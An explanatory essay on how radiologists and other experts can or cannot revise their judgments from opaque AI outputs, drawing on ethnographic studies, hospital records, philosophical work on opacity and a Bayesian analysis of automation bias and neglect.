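# Whether experts can revise their knowledge from the outputs of black-box models

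## What it means to revise a judgment on an output that gives no reasons

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs by fitting them to large amounts of data instead of writing the rules by hand. Doctors use the resulting models to read scans, and courts and employers use them for decisions about people's freedom and jobs. Many of these models give no reasons for their answers, which is why people call them black boxes. An expert who disagrees with a model's answer has to decide whether to change their mind. Researchers in philosophy, psychology and organization studies have asked what has to happen for that change to improve the expert's own knowledge rather than just replace one answer with another.

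Suppose a radiologist is searching a CT scan for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. A nodule looks like a small white circle on the scan, but so do hundreds of patches of normal tissue and bone. She goes through the images and concludes that there is no nodule. Then she clicks an icon, and the display jumps to one image with a circle drawn around a spot and shows nothing else. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched radiologists at a large American teaching hospital work with a tool of this kind. One radiologist wanted to know how the tool could tell that one spot was a nodule and another was not.

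The radiologist now has two conflicting knowledge claims, her own that "there is no nodule" and the model's that "this spot is a nodule". A knowledge claim is a judgment presented as true, whether by an expert or in a model's output. The circle is an opaque output, an answer whose reasons the person using it cannot inspect. If she changes her verdict on this scan, or just becomes less sure of it, she has made a case revision. A lasting revision is a change in what she knows in general, such as getting better at spotting nodules behind a rib, and it would show on new scans with the tool switched off. She can easily make a case revision without a lasting one, by correctly adding this nodule to the report but having no better idea of what to look for in future scans.

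Complying with the output is something else again. She might add the spot because she is tired, or because she would have to defend herself if the tool turned out to be right, and go on thinking that it is a blood vessel. The report has changed and her belief has not. In the same hospital's pediatric department, a tool estimated the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays and filled its estimate into the report automatically, so a radiologist could comply by doing nothing. The estimates came in years and months, although the radiologists themselves worked in whole years. One of them admitted that if anybody asked how she knew a bone age was 11 years and 8 months, she would have no answer. (Philosophers disagree about whether a good enough track record would let her claim to know it anyway.)

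An expert can also revise her judgment without changing her report. A radiologist who keeps "no nodule" in the report but now has doubts has revised her confidence, and nobody reading the report could tell. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish reflective agreement, in which the expert has worked out how the output relates to her own view, from blind acceptance. Both result in the same written report, so a study that only counts how often experts switch to the model's answer will not distinguish them.

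The formal theory of belief revision, which goes back to work by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson in 1985, sets conditions that a set of beliefs should meet after new information comes in, but leaves open how anyone gets there. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) recounts findings from psychology that people confronted with a conflict first try to understand where it comes from, and only then decide what to give up. In the paper's own three user studies, people also tended to let an explanation of the conflict guide the revision. Without reasons, the radiologist gets stuck at the first step. She can see that her verdict and the circle conflict, but the tool offers nothing that would explain why.

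### Where the opacity comes from

In an often-cited 2016 article, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists as scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy.

Secrecy is the easiest source of opacity to understand. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its owner keeps the workings private, but the documentation suggests they are not especially complicated, so publishing them would presumably make the program mostly understandable. A model can also be opaque because of technical illiteracy, when the user lacks the training to read its code or understand its design. But Wood and Rebera (2026) observe in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that even people with the right skills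 cannot work through a network with so many connections, and that developers may replace the model before anyone finishes reviewing it.

That leaves complexity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025), a text about AI in medicine, calls "cognitive mismatch". The model works by mathematical optimization over a huge number of variables, and people do not reason that way. Even if an engineer could trace every calculation behind the circle, the intermediate quantities might not correspond to anything a radiologist has a word for, such as an edge or a density. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, called this "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) concludes from it that nobody can say how the model accounts for what it is supposed to be about.

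*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that complexity is partly a choice, since whoever deploys an algorithm also selected it, and more explainable alternatives often perform nearly as well. Useful disclosures are also often possible for models that nobody can fully explain. Because opacity can help an organization avoid accountability, the paper advises against taking claims of technical opacity at face value. In the case of the bone-age tool, Lebovitz and colleagues learned from the published research that the algorithm could produce maps of the areas on the X-ray that mattered most to a result, but the hospital's version did not include them. The maps might not have helped, but the radiologists knew so little about how the tool reached its results partly because of how somebody had set up the software, a cause that none of Burrell's three sources of opacity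 quite covers.

### Opaque to whom

Humphreys also supplied the definition of opacity that philosophers of the subject usually start from. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) gives the 2009 version, in which a system is opaque to a person X at a given moment if X does not yet know at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements". Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. The same tool can be opaque to the radiologist and less so to the engineer who built it, and it can become less opaque to either of them over time.

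Taken literally, the definition is very strict, because a single unknown element makes a system opaque. Zednik makes it more usable by asking which elements a given person could cite to explain the output. The answer depends on the person's job. An engineer who wants to repair the model may need its internal variables. If the radiologist were given all the numerical weights, she would know much more about the tool but still not know why it circled this spot and not its neighbor.

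Humphreys calls a process "essentially" opaque to an agent only if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. Zednik takes "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, better analytic techniques can make fewer systems essentially opaque, though some may remain so.

We can also distinguish kinds of opacity by what a person does not understand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the opacity of a model's predictions from the opacity of how it learned to make them. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) makes a related distinction between explaining a system's mechanism and explaining one particular decision. The radiologist lacks an explanation of one decision. She may know from published research that tools like hers find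 nodules about as often as radiologists do, and may even know something about the training data. This knowledge helps her evaluate the tool as a whole, but she still does not know what the tool picked up in this patient's lung.

Lebovitz and colleagues call her situation "opacity of AI-in-use", and it can arise even when someone can explain the result. A lack of time alone can cause it. The hospital's breast radiologists spent less than three minutes on an average case, so an explanation that took ten minutes to understand would have left the output as opaque to them as before.

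### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of research on how people with different specialties work together. *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile, 2004) describes three increasingly difficult situations in product development. When specialists already share a vocabulary, such as a technical specification, they can transfer what they know. When something new comes up and the shared terms no longer mean the same to everyone, they have to translate. When their interests also diverge, they have to transform their knowledge, which is difficult because they have put time and effort into what they already know.

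Carlile (2004), in *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*, describes how General Electric started selling jet engines at cost in the early 1990s and making its money on servicing them. That worked only if the engines were easy to service, so the company brought maintenance workers together with its design engineers, and the workers sometimes pushed for changes to the design. Its rival Pratt and Whitney also bought service companies, but it left its engineering as it was and mostly lost money servicing its own engines.

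In *Collaborating on Multi-party Information Systems Development Projects* (2005), Levina followed a publisher and a consulting firm as they built a website. She found that collaborators added to each other's work, ignored it or challenged it. The consultants at first ignored much of what the publisher had given them, and even lost their copy of its strategic plan. Later, graphic designers added colors to page layouts that others had drawn up, and neither company much liked the result. One of the publisher's staff complained that the consultants had never really pushed back. An objection amounts to a challenge when evidence or reasons support it and it comes while it can still change the outcome.

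Levina was later one of the three researchers at the hospital. Earlier work had shown experts changing their minds by probing one another's reasons, and the team asked what could replace this when a judgment comes from a black box. In the one department that regularly used the outputs, they found a set of "AI interrogation practices", which are things experts do to relate their own knowledge claims to those of an AI tool, such as re-examining the spot it marked.

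Carlile's vocabulary only partly applies here. The engineers and the maintenance workers could each compromise, but a diagnostic tool has no interests to negotiate over, and American regulators do not let an approved tool keep learning during clinical use. Between software updates, only the radiologist can transform what they know.

### Is a human colleague any less opaque?

Human experts cannot fully explain their judgments either. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1950s and 1960s that much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can use it but cannot put all of it into words. A radiologist may be sure that a shadow looks wrong but struggle to say why.

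She can usually give some of her reasons, though. One radiologist at the hospital taught her students to follow a white spot from image to image, because a spot that continues along a path is probably a blood vessel, and one that stops abruptly may be a nodule. That is only a fraction of what she knows, but the students can test it on the next scan. Colleagues can also ask follow-up questions, and their training in the same field gives them a fair idea of what to ask. By contrast, when two pediatric radiologists tried to work out the reasoning of the bone-age tool, one suggested that they might have grounds to disagree with it if it was relying on the wrist bones. The other asked whether it was, but neither of them knew, and the discussion ended there.

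Some philosophers think this comparison is too generous to people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that we hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because we overestimate how transparent human decisions are. There is decent psychological evidence for their view. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022), who disagrees with them, describes an experiment in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other picture and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society, suspect that people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly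 believe they understand how humans decide. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a machine's explanations should resemble the everyday reasons people give for their actions, and need not describe its internal architecture.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and the second is that, if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Peters rejects the first premise. He argues that people who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it afterwards, even if it was not what originally moved them. A radiologist who says she called a nodule benign because it had not grown in five years is then under some pressure to worry about the next one that does grow. Software that generates explanations after the fact does not regulate itself in this way. Peters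 claims only that this self-regulation makes people more transparent some of the time, but that is enough to refute the claim that people are always as opaque as AI.

Hill accepts the first premise but disputes the second. He argues that people are opaque in much the same way as one another and that we have had a long time to get used to it, whereas models differ in their data, design and goals, and change quickly. His examples range from new forms of discrimination to the destruction of humanity, but the point also applies to a single scan. A radiologist has some idea of what a tired colleague tends to miss, but much less idea of what the software tends to miss. The argument is somewhat weaker when a department has used the same tool for years, although the vendor of the lung tool had updated it many times, and each update may have made some of that experience out of date.

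For the radiologist with the circled spot, I think both sides concentrate on the wrong thing.

The dispute is over whether a stated reason accurately reports what produced a decision. The radiologist's revision depends more on whether she can test the reason against the patient. If a colleague tells her that the spot stops abruptly from one image to the next, she can scroll through the images to check, and what she sees is evidence about the spot even if the colleague's verdict came from a hunch. The tool gives her only a location, so she has to come up with the reasons for or against a nodule herself.

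## How radiologists check an unexplained result against other evidence

Radiologists can look for those reasons by going back to the scan. Lebovitz and colleagues spent ten months, starting in January 2019, studying when radiologists did this and when they did not. They observed 40 radiologists in three of the hospital's departments for more than 500 hours. They took detailed notes on over 1,000 diagnoses, some made with AI and some without, and held 33 interviews, most of them informal conversations during work or short breaks. The radiologists were also training students and residents, so they often reasoned out loud, which let the researchers record how they reached a diagnosis.

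Each department had its own tool, for lung cancer, breast cancer or bone age. All three tools used neural networks, had good published test results and produced no explanations. Radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the tool's result. In every department the two conflicted in most of the cases the researchers watched, but only the lung radiologists regularly made use of the conflicts.

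### Lung scans

A radiologist looking for lung nodules can settle her doubts in many ways before she opens the tool. She scrolls through the scan in five-millimeter slices to get an overview, then again in one-millimeter slices. She follows white spots from slice to slice, changes the contrast settings to bring out differences in the tissue, and pulls up old scans. One radiologist called a three-millimeter nodule benign because it had been the same size on a scan from five years earlier.

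When the tool circled a spot the radiologist had passed over, she ran the same checks on it again. Lebovitz and colleagues call these repeated checks AI interrogation practices.

A radiologist, whom the researchers call Dr. T, had finished reading a scan when he opened the tool's results and found three marks on spots he had not flagged. He was puzzled. Before accepting or dismissing the marks, he went back to the images of each area to work out what the tool might have picked up and how it fitted with his own reading. He rejected one mark and accepted the other two, so his report now listed two nodules he would otherwise have left out. The researchers do not record why he accepted or rejected each mark.

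"Interrogation" is a slightly misleading word for this, because nobody can question the tool, and radiologists do all of their checking on the scan. Dr. T ended up with better evidence about three spots in a patient's lung, but no better idea of how the tool had chosen them. That evidence can be enough for a well-founded case revision.

His colleague Dr. F looked at two unexpected marks and decided that they were bits of bone protruding from the chest, which can resemble a nodule. This gave him a reason to reject the marks and a guess at why the tool had made them. He could confirm the bone on the scan, but not that it was why the tool had made the marks. Still, the guess gave him some explanation for the conflict, which people tend to look for before they decide which belief to give up.

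Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish three ways an expert can reconcile her own claim with the model's. She can overrule the model, as Dr. F did, reflectively agree with it, or synthesize the two claims into a judgment that neither contained at the start. The paper gives no separate example of synthesis, and the categories overlap in practice. Dr. T overruled the tool on one spot and agreed with it on two others, but his finished report matched neither his first reading nor the tool's output, so the report as a whole looks like a synthesis.

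These checks took extra time, but the radiologists thought they were worth it. A conflicting mark from the tool made them less certain at first, but after checking it they felt more confident in their diagnosis, even when they had overruled the tool. One afternoon the results failed to load for Dr. V. She messaged the technician, then phoned, and started another case while she waited. When she learned that the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the results. She explained that the tool occasionally picked up something real that she had looked at and ignored.

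The lung radiologists did not question the tool's result when it agreed with them, though. If neither the radiologist nor the tool had found a nodule, the radiologist felt reassured and moved on. This makes sense with a heavy workload, but it means nobody looks for a nodule that both have missed. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports evidence of this risk from a test in which the AI wrongly cleared some mammograms. On those cases, sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) was 32 percent higher among radiologists working without the AI than among those who used it.

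### Mammograms and bone ages

The breast radiologists each evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day, so they had little time for each. Their tool marked the mammogram with a star for a mass, a triangle for a calcification (a fleck of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) and a plus sign for both. One radiologist could not understand why it had marked some calcifications and not others that looked identical to her. The radiologists mostly glanced at the marks and dismissed them, or "blew them off", as one put it. They also disregarded missing marks. A radiologist who was worried about an area felt that she could not call off a biopsy just because the tool had not marked it.

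Lebovitz and colleagues count this as ignoring the tool without much reflection. That seems a bit harsh in some cases. One breast radiologist dismissed marks because the mass had already appeared on images from a couple of years before. That is a good reason, and close to the one that satisfied the lung radiologist about the three-millimeter nodule. The breast radiologist had done her checking before she opened the tool. An observer watching her click past a mark cannot easily tell whether she is ignoring it or has already ruled it out.

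The pediatric radiologists had a different problem, which was that they had no further evidence to check the tool's answer against. To estimate a child's bone age, they compared a single X-ray of the hand with an atlas, a book with one standard image for each year of age. They did seven or eight of these a day and did not find them especially hard until the tool gave a different answer. The radiologist who could not have defended "11 years 8 months" judged another child to be between 8 and 9, while the tool's answer was between 9 and 10 and closer to 10. She said she would try to find out why, and went back to the same X-ray and atlas she had already used. She found nothing new and kept her estimate.

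The radiologist was willing to engage with the model's bone-age estimate, but she had nothing left to examine. When a model circles a spot on a lung scan, a radiologist can look there again and may notice something she missed. She can't do this with a bone-age estimate, because it is a single number for the whole hand. An atlas with one picture per year is also too coarse to show whether a child's bone age is 11 years and 8 months or 11 years and 5 months.

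Management researchers use "augmentation" for people and AI doing a task together, and "automation" for the machine taking over. Lebovitz and colleagues call how the lung department worked engaged augmentation, because the radiologists there regularly related the tool's results to their own judgments and were willing to change their minds. For the other two departments they write unengaged "augmentation", in scare quotes, because experts who either ignore a tool's outputs or accept them blindly only appear to be working with it. They argue that this is much closer to automation. The argument holds for an expert who accepts every output, but a radiologist who ignores every mark is in effect working without the machine.

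### Why one department checked and two did not

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three conditions may lead experts to interrogate a tool: the tool reduces their uncertainty, they have enough time, and they have other rich sources of evidence to check the result against.

| | Lung CT | Mammography | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tool reduce uncertainty? | Yes, once radiologists had checked its marks | Rarely, though some found it useful for very dense tissue | No, and the task had seemed easy without it |
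| Was there time? | Little, but radiologists made time | Under three minutes a case | Little, with 40 to 50 other diagnoses a day |
| Was there other evidence? | Many slices, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Eight images, earlier mammograms, patient records | One X-ray and an atlas |

The conditions are plausible, but the study cannot test them because the researchers drew them from the same three departments they fit. The lung department did best on all three conditions, so the study cannot show whether any one of them would have been enough. Mammography comes closest to separating them, because the breast radiologists had a fair amount of other evidence and very little time. But their tool also marked a lot of harmless tissue, and they might have dismissed its marks just as quickly with ten minutes a case.

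The condition on uncertainty is also odd, because the drop in uncertainty resulted from the checking and so cannot have prompted it. In all three departments, an unexplained conflicting result at first made radiologists less certain, and the lung radiologists became more certain only after they had checked it. Radiologists more likely start checking because they expect it to be useful, and Dr. V's remark about the occasional real find suggests that this expectation comes from experience. The breast radiologists also had years of experience with a tool, but they had come to expect that checking would not be useful.

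The hospital was also unusual because it had plenty of resources and world-leading specialists, and worked under strict American regulation. The researchers suspect that unengaged use would be more common in hospitals with less money and lower standards of care. The tools date from 2019 or earlier.

### Later studies of radiologists

More recent interviews also point to the importance of time. In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists from hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had used AI in clinical work or research. All 18 named time as a key factor in whether they would use a tool, and 17 named accuracy, but only half brought up transparency. Two said that even a very accurate tool would not be worth using if it slowed them down a lot, while three would give up some time if patients benefited.

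These answers are mainly about whether to use a tool at all, rather than whether to check its results. Three of the radiologists would accept some false alarms as long as they could verify them quickly, which is more relevant to checking. If a tool circles a rib on a CT scan, a radiologist can dismiss it in seconds. But if each false alarm takes her a minute, a tool that produces several per patient soon becomes unusable.

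The condition that experts need rich evidence looks weaker. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI on chest X-rays every day for about four years. Several said they read the X-ray, form a preliminary diagnosis, open the AI's output, and then go back to the X-ray to compare. If the AI flags something unexpected, they look at that spot again. A chest X-ray offers far less to explore than the many slices of a CT scan, so by Lebovitz and colleagues' reasoning, these radiologists should have struggled to interrogate the AI's results.

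One possible explanation is that the radiologists worked with heatmaps, colored overlays that highlight the suspicious area, though these may not accurately reflect how a model reached its result. A highlighted area can be worth checking even when there is only one image. But the mammography tool also marked locations, so the heatmaps cannot be a sufficient explanation. The Thai radiologists also read an average of about 31 chest X-rays a day, which presumably left them more time for each.

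All of this is based on what the radiologists said about themselves. People are likely to describe their routine as it goes on a good day, and nobody observed these radiologists on a busy afternoon. One of them also said that some doctors accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong, because they are afraid to disagree with it.

The Thai radiologists also said that they had learned where their tools tend to go wrong, and that they rechecked those findings more carefully. In *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices* (2025), Galsgaard and Buch similarly found that radiologists and radiographers (the staff who take the images) at two Danish hospitals develop a new kind of expertise in when to trust, question or override an AI's suggestions. Lebovitz and colleagues had raised the possibility that the pediatric radiologists, whose tool was new, would develop interrogation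 practices with time. The breast department is a reason for caution, because long experience with a tool can also teach radiologists that its marks are usually worthless, so they stop looking and spend their time on something else.

Few radiologists seem to take an AI result at face value when it conflicts with their own reading. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) reports a survey of radiologists who read scans remotely and use a tool that detects bleeding in the skull. Of 65 respondents, about half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and only two trusted it when it did not. The others may still check conflicting results very carefully, since distrusting a result is a reason to check it. But the responses suggest that many of them use the tool mostly to confirm what they already think.

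The usefulness of a tool probably also varies from place to place. For *Towards Clinically Useful AI*, Zając, Andersen and colleagues (2025) visited nine medical sites in Denmark and Kenya and asked radiologists how AI could help them with chest X-rays. They concluded that usefulness depends on the type of site, the staff's expertise, the patient and the situation. The radiologists were imagining future tools, so the study is not evidence of how they would treat a conflicting result. But it makes it less likely that a list of conditions from one hospital will hold everywhere.

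### Evidence from hospital records

Interviews and observation reveal little about what happens across thousands of patients. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) analyzed 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists in one American hospital system had read for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. In August 2019, the hospital system began introducing an AI tool that flagged suspected clots and displayed a key image with a heat map over the suspicious area.

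The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the flags in the first year and 12 percent in the second, after which the rate roughly leveled off. The records fit three explanations. The radiologists may have learned from patients' later results that the flags were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias and stopped thinking about them. Fear of liability for a missed clot could also have played a part.

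Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used a rough measure of engagement: how often a radiologist hovered the cursor over the flagged image before signing the report. They sorted the radiologists into four groups by this measure. The group that hovered least, on about 8 percent of alerts, and the group that hovered most, on about 45 percent, both agreed with 81 percent of the flags. Agreement peaked at 91 percent in a group that hovered on 26 percent. The researchers suggest that the group that hovered least was bypassing the tool, while the group that hovered most was vetting it and finding reasons to reject some of its flags.

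If they are right, engaged and unengaged radiologists can agree at the same rate. But hovering is a weak measure of engagement, because a radiologist can study the full scan without touching the preview, or rest her cursor on the preview while thinking about something else. There is also no record of what she thought before the alert appeared, and if she had already seen the clot, she did not revise her view by agreeing.

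The records also show that some radiologists rejected half of the flags while others in the same hospital system, using the same tool, accepted nearly all of them. Some read only a handful of scans, so part of this difference is probably chance. Neither years of experience nor the time of day made a clear difference. The three conditions describe a department and its tool, so even if they are correct, they leave much of the variation between individuals unexplained.

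This evidence doesn't show that checking leads to better diagnoses, because Lebovitz and colleagues had no data on how patients fared. One of their cases shows why it is hard to tell whether a diagnosis was right. A breast radiologist was looking at new images of a woman whom a colleague had called back because of a suspicious area. She opened the earlier mammogram, noticed that the tool had not marked the area, and then judged it to be benign. Perhaps the tool had been right and the extra imaging was unnecessary, but it would take years of follow-up to be sure. Researchers often have to use another expert's opinion as the correct answer, and that opinion may also be wrong. Even careful checking can lead an expert to a mistake, and Lebovitz and colleagues warn that experts who routinely change their judgments to match a tool's results may adopt its errors.

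Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had data on outcomes, but these do not settle the matter either. After the tool arrived, patient mortality stayed roughly the same, and radiologists still diagnosed a clot on about 10 percent of scans. Among patients whose flag the radiologist had rejected and who had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 65 percent had no clot on the second scan and that 31 percent had one. So most of the rejections may have been right. But very few patients came back for a second scan, and a clot on that scan could have formed after the first.

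### Beyond radiology

Lebovitz and colleagues expect their findings to apply wherever experts must combine a model's claims with their own knowledge to make critical decisions, and they give judges, human resource managers and military experts as examples. They do not expect the findings to apply where mistakes have minor consequences, as in grammar checking or advertising.

Research on other professions points to influences that the three conditions leave out. In *The AI of the Beholder*, Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta (2024) cite Anthony's 2018 argument that how far people question a tool's built-in assumptions depends on their professional status as well as their expertise. They also cite Goto's finding that the institutions of the auditing profession influenced how individual auditors made sense of AI. Their own research in England's National Health Service found that views of AI differed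 within a single profession. Front-line radiology staff tended to see AI as a threat to their control over their work, while people in other roles more often thought it complemented or extended what they did.

In the American hospital, by contrast, senior and junior radiologists used the tools in much the same way. But all 40 were either licensed doctors or senior fellows with a job offer, so even the most junior were in a fairly secure position to disagree.

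## How far an output should move an expert, and how far it does

The pediatric radiologist with the bone-age estimate had nothing left to check, and a busy colleague may have no time to check. Probability theory gives an exact rule for how much the model's answer alone should change either radiologist's mind, even if the model gives no reasons. The radiologist only has to know how often the model gives that answer when the answer is true and how often when it is false.

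### An answer without reasons as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30 percent means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

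The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the output is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a spot is a nodule, and then the tool flags it. In tests, the tool flagged 85 percent of nodules (its sensitivity) and 20 percent of harmless spots (a specificity of 80 percent). The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore 0.85/0.20, or 4.25. Multiplying her odds by this ratio raises them from 0.43 to 1.82, a probability of about 65 percent.

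She still doesn't know why the tool flagged the spot, but she didn't need to know that for the calculation. If the ratio is right, her case revision is well founded even though the output is opaque. A missing flag is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19, which would lower her estimate from 30 percent to about 7 percent. The breast radiologist who would go ahead with a biopsy despite a missing mark may still have been right, since even a 7 percent chance of cancer can justify a biopsy.

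The likelihood ratio is hard to know because developers measure sensitivity and specificity on particular sets of patients, and the tool may do worse on a doctor's own patients. Under Bayes' rule, she also adds the output to her own reasons, whereas some philosophers think the output should replace those reasons if the model's track record is good enough, which is called preemption.

### When the expert and the model look at the same scan

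The 65 percent figure also holds only if the flag is independent of what the radiologist has already seen. That is unlikely, because she and the tool looked at the same scan.

If she is well calibrated, 30 of every 100 spots she puts at 30 percent are nodules and 70 are harmless. Those 70 look enough like nodules to worry a radiologist, so they will probably also fool the tool more often than typical harmless spots do. Suppose the tool flags 28 of them (40 percent) and 24 of the 30 nodules (80 percent). The likelihood ratio of a flag among these spots is then only 2. Of the 52 flagged spots, 24 are nodules, so her new estimate for a flagged spot should be about 46 percent.

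A radiologist can find the 4.25 in a published test of the tool, but not the 2, which depends on her as much as on the tool. A hospital could estimate the 2 if radiologists wrote down a probability for each spot before opening the results and someone later established which spots were nodules. Without such records, she has to guess how much of the tool's evidence she already has, even though she can't see that evidence.

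### Two weights and three errors

Real experts do not multiply odds in their heads. To describe what they do instead, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use an equation that adapts a 1980 model by the economist David Grether. In words, it is:

log(new odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the output) + d × log(own odds)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so b can weight the output and d can weight the expert's own judgment. If both weights are 1 and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the expert has already seen, the equation is Bayes' rule.

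An expert shows automation neglect if b is smaller than d, meaning she gives the output too little weight relative to her own information. She shows automation bias if b is larger than d. If both weights are 0.5, she favors neither source but is too hesitant, so her estimate ends up too close to 50 percent.

Signal dependence neglect is the error of treating the output as independent of one's own evidence when both rest partly on the same data. In the example, an expert who makes this error would use a likelihood ratio of 4.25 when she should use 2. She can make it whatever her weights are, so it can occur together with errors in the weights. The table shows the radiologist's final probability if she starts at 30 percent and d is 1.

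| How she treats the flag | Full weight (b = 1) | Half weight (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for the overlap (ratio 2) | 46% | 38% |
| Assumes independence (ratio 4.25) | 65% | 47% |

A radiologist who makes both errors gets 47 percent, which is almost exactly right, but only by luck. If the next flag is independent of what she saw, the same habits will again take her to 47 percent, when the right answer is 65 percent.

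The errors also differ in how much harm they can do. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if an expert's only error is automation neglect, with d at 1, a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would never expect seeing the output to make her decision worse. Her estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever she changes her decision, the perfect reasoner would have changed it too. An expert with automation bias can move her estimate too far and change her decision on evidence too weak to justify it.

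Signal dependence neglect can even move an expert in the wrong direction. Suppose 15 percent of patients have some condition. A radiologist puts one patient at 40 percent because of a hazy patch on the X-ray, and the AI predicts 30 percent. On its own, that prediction is a reason for concern, because it is twice the usual rate. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by about 2.4 and arrives at 62 percent, which is higher than either estimate. But the AI's prediction probably already reflects the same hazy patch, with less weight on it than she gave it, and in that case she should probably lower her estimate.

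### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues looked for these errors in professional radiologists. They recruited 227, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and used chest X-rays from 324 past Stanford patients. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition but no reasons. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They reported the probability of each condition on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities in and around the heart.

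The researchers also needed to compare the same radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without the AI. So 33 radiologists read 60 patients' cases four times each, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 read 50 patients' cases first without the AI and then with it. The remaining 159 saw each patient's case only once.

Many of these conditions have no definitive test. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only with imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who read every X-ray alongside the patient's clinical history. A condition counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50 percent. If the AI detected something that the panel had missed, a radiologist who rightly followed it would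 be marked wrong.

By this standard, the AI alone did better than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its AUC, a measure of how well estimates separate patients with a condition from those without it, was 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own estimate would have reached 0.88. The AI's lead depends on using the panel as the standard. Measured against the average judgment of the other participants, the AI did better than only 43 to 48 percent of the radiologists. The findings on what happened when radiologists saw the AI's predictions held under both standards.

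Seeing the AI's predictions shrank the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18 percent, but on average it did not make the radiologists more accurate. Clinical history, which is contextual information the AI was not given, did help, reducing their distance from the panel's verdict by 4 percent. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer becomes more likely without one. Such information can also give an expert grounds to overrule a model.

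The average was flat because gains and losses canceled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. The AI's predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that the condition was absent.

A perfect reasoner would not, on average, get worse by learning more, so the radiologists must have been making some mistake. To find out which, the researchers estimated how far each radiologist should have moved. They measured how well the AI's prediction forecast the panel's verdict after accounting for the radiologist's unaided estimates. The best-fitting version of the equation had weights of 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, and in it the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence. The radiologists gave the AI far too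 little weight and also double-counted the evidence they shared with it. With those values of b and d, the radiologist who started at 30 percent would go to about 41 percent after seeing the flag.

The two errors are hard to tell apart. If the researchers assumed that radiologists allowed for the overlap correctly, their estimate of b doubled to 0.53. But that version fit the data much worse and could not explain why uncertain predictions did harm. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists tended to raise their estimates, although a perfect reasoner would have lowered them on average. This happened in the hazy patch example.

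The researchers also sorted the radiologists' assessments by how signal dependence neglect would affect them. In 23 percent of cases, it would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and those estimates got worse with the AI. In another 25 percent, it would move the estimate in the right direction without overshooting, and those estimates got much better. In the remaining half, where the radiologist might overshoot, the estimates got slightly worse.

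Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This is evidence against the idea that fear of liability explains part of this pattern by making them willing to raise an estimate because of the AI but not to lower one.

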